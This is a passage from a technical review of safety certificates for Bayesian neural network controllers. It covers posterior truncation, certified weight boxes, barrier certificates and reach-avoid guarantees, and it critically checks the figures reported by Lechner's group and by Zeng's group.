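To check that the system can't leave the invariant, the solver needs one copy of the controller and two copies of g, one for the current state and one for the next. For the pendulum, this means up to 16 + 2 × 12 = 40 ReLU neurons, each with its own 0-or-1 variable, and for collision avoidance up to 80. The solver must also cover the whole invariant at once, where far more neurons can switch on or off than in a small region around one image.

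The dynamics must be linear or piecewise linear. Lechner and colleagues mention solvers that accept other nonlinear functions, but these handle only smaller problems.

### What truncation costs

Rejecting whole weight vectors is practical when the box holds 0.45 of the posterior, since the controller then needs about two draws per step. If the box holds 9.0 × 10⁻⁷, the controller needs over a million draws on average, and at 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹ the controller would in practice never accept one. If the weights are independent, the controller can instead redraw only the weights that fall outside their intervals, which gives the same distribution. At a margin of 0.5 standard deviations, each weight then needs about 2.6 draws on average.

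Truncating the posterior still removes some of its uncertainty. A Gaussian cut off at two standard deviations keeps 88% of its original standard deviation, but one cut off at 0.5 keeps only 28%. The total variation distance between the original and truncated posteriors is 1 − P(W), which is 0.55 for the linear system with a fixed first layer and almost 1 for the version with all weights random. The second controller is safe, but its random behaviour no longer reflects the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data.

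The exact probabilities in the table may be wrong. Zeng and colleagues' values match 97 random weights for the linear system and the pendulum, and 163 for collision avoidance, but the layer sizes that Lechner and colleagues list give 65 and 115. Counting every input twice would give the larger numbers, and this may have happened because of the split into positive and negative parts. With 65 weights, the smallest probability would be about 8 × 10⁻²⁸, which is still negligible.

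Random actions help a controller improve in reinforcement learning by letting it try things out. Lechner and colleagues sketch a procedure that certifies a box of weights, collects experience with weights from it, updates the mean weights and moves them back into the box if they have left it. The network with the new mean weights is then safe, but a new box around those weights needs its own certificate. If the new mean lies on the edge of the old box, the new box may have to be small. The paper reports no experiments with this procedure.

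### Several boxes and continuous time

A verifier that bounds P_safe can add up the probabilities of separately certified boxes of weights. This isn't generally valid for a controller that draws new weights at every step, because each box may have a different invariant. A draw from the first box can take the system outside the second box's invariant, where a draw from the second box may be unsafe.

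Zeng and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the same property of every box. Their method also covers systems that evolve in continuous time, and works in three steps:

1. Fit a polynomial p(x) to the action of the network with the mean weights.
2. Find a number γ such that the system is safe under any continuous controller whose action always stays within γ of p(x).
3. Draw weight vectors, build small boxes around them, and keep each box whose networks all stay within γ of p(x) at every state.

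The second step uses a barrier certificate, a function B that is positive or zero at the starting states and negative at the unsafe ones. Wherever B is zero, it must increase along the system's motion, so the system can't cross into the region where B is negative. An optimiser searches for B and the largest γ together. The third step divides the state space into cells and limits how fast the actions can change within each cell.

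Their results for the same six controllers appear below. The central box is the certified box around the posterior mean.

| Task and random weights | Margin of the central box | Probability of the central box | Probability of all boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, second layer | 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Linear, all | 2.3 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Pendulum, second layer | 2.4 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Pendulum, all | 2.4 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
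| Collision, second layer | 3.4 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Collision, all | 3.0 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

They also report totals of 0.95 to 0.98 on six nonlinear systems with up to seven state variables, again with 16 hidden neurons.

The totals need an independent check. Zeng and colleagues base their removal of overlaps on the 2020 algorithm for P_safe, and any mistake in that step could make the totals too high. For 5,000 boxes around random draws to hold 0.90 of a posterior over 97 weights, their margin must be at least 2.4 standard deviations, even if none of them overlap. That is wide for boxes that Zeng and colleagues call small, and they do not state the margin they used.

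### Certificates that allow a small risk

Lechner and colleagues require safety for every sequence of draws, however unlikely. A less strict certificate bounds the probability that the system ever fails. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) gives such a certificate for ordinary controllers that observe the state with random errors. The certificate is a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. The probability of staying safe forever from x₀ is then at least 1 − B(x₀).

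The argument also works when the controller draws new weights at each step. In the example with one state variable, take B(x) = x¹⁶. Each step multiplies B by (1.5 − w)¹⁶, which averages about 0.31 under the full Gaussian posterior, so B falls on average and no truncation is needed. At x₀ = 0.5, B is 1/65,536, so the system stays safe forever with probability at least 0.99998. The state usually shrinks, which makes later failures ever less likely, so the risk does not build up as it does in the calculation with 0.001 per step. If the controller instead drew w once and kept it, the probability of staying safe would be only 0.977, since any w below 0.5 makes the state grow at every step.

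This approach fails if Gaussian disturbances affect the system at every step, because one will eventually be large enough to make the system unsafe. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) instead require the system to reach a target without first becoming unsafe, with at least a chosen probability and no time limit. They train a network as the certificate and test the method on three tasks with random dynamics.

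In a 2022 talk, *Closed-loop Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks and Stochastic Control Systems*, Lechner listed random controllers in random systems as future work. One obstacle is averaging over the weights. The method he described for random dynamics divides the range of the random variables into cells and bounds the certificate on each cell. With 65 weights, even splitting each weight's range in half would create 2^65 cells.

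### Later work on scaling and uncertain dynamics

No later paper appears to have gone much further than Zeng and colleagues on BNN controllers, but research on certificates for ordinary controllers has continued. *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2025) presents an algorithm that takes a network already trained as a barrier function and computes a region of states where it is provably a barrier function. The algorithm is efficient only for shallow networks.

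*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) trains a controller and a barrier function together, both restricted to monotone networks. Its loss is zero only if the barrier conditions hold at every state, so a loss of exactly zero proves that they hold. Lechner and colleagues' loss covers only sampled states and counterexamples, so it can be zero even when the invariant is invalid.

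Other methods cover only a limited time. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) uses bound propagation to verify controllers over a fixed number of steps. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes methods that test a learned certificate on simulated runs, which gives a statistical guarantee for a limited period.

*Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* also uses an unlimited horizon, but its Bayesian uncertainty is in the physical system. It takes a set of parameter values with posterior probability 1 − η and looks for control actions that keep the system inside a safe set for all of them. This set of parameters plays the same role as the weight box. A designer can reject controller weights outside the box but can't reject a machine's true parameters, so the probability η that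 they lie outside the set remains as a risk.
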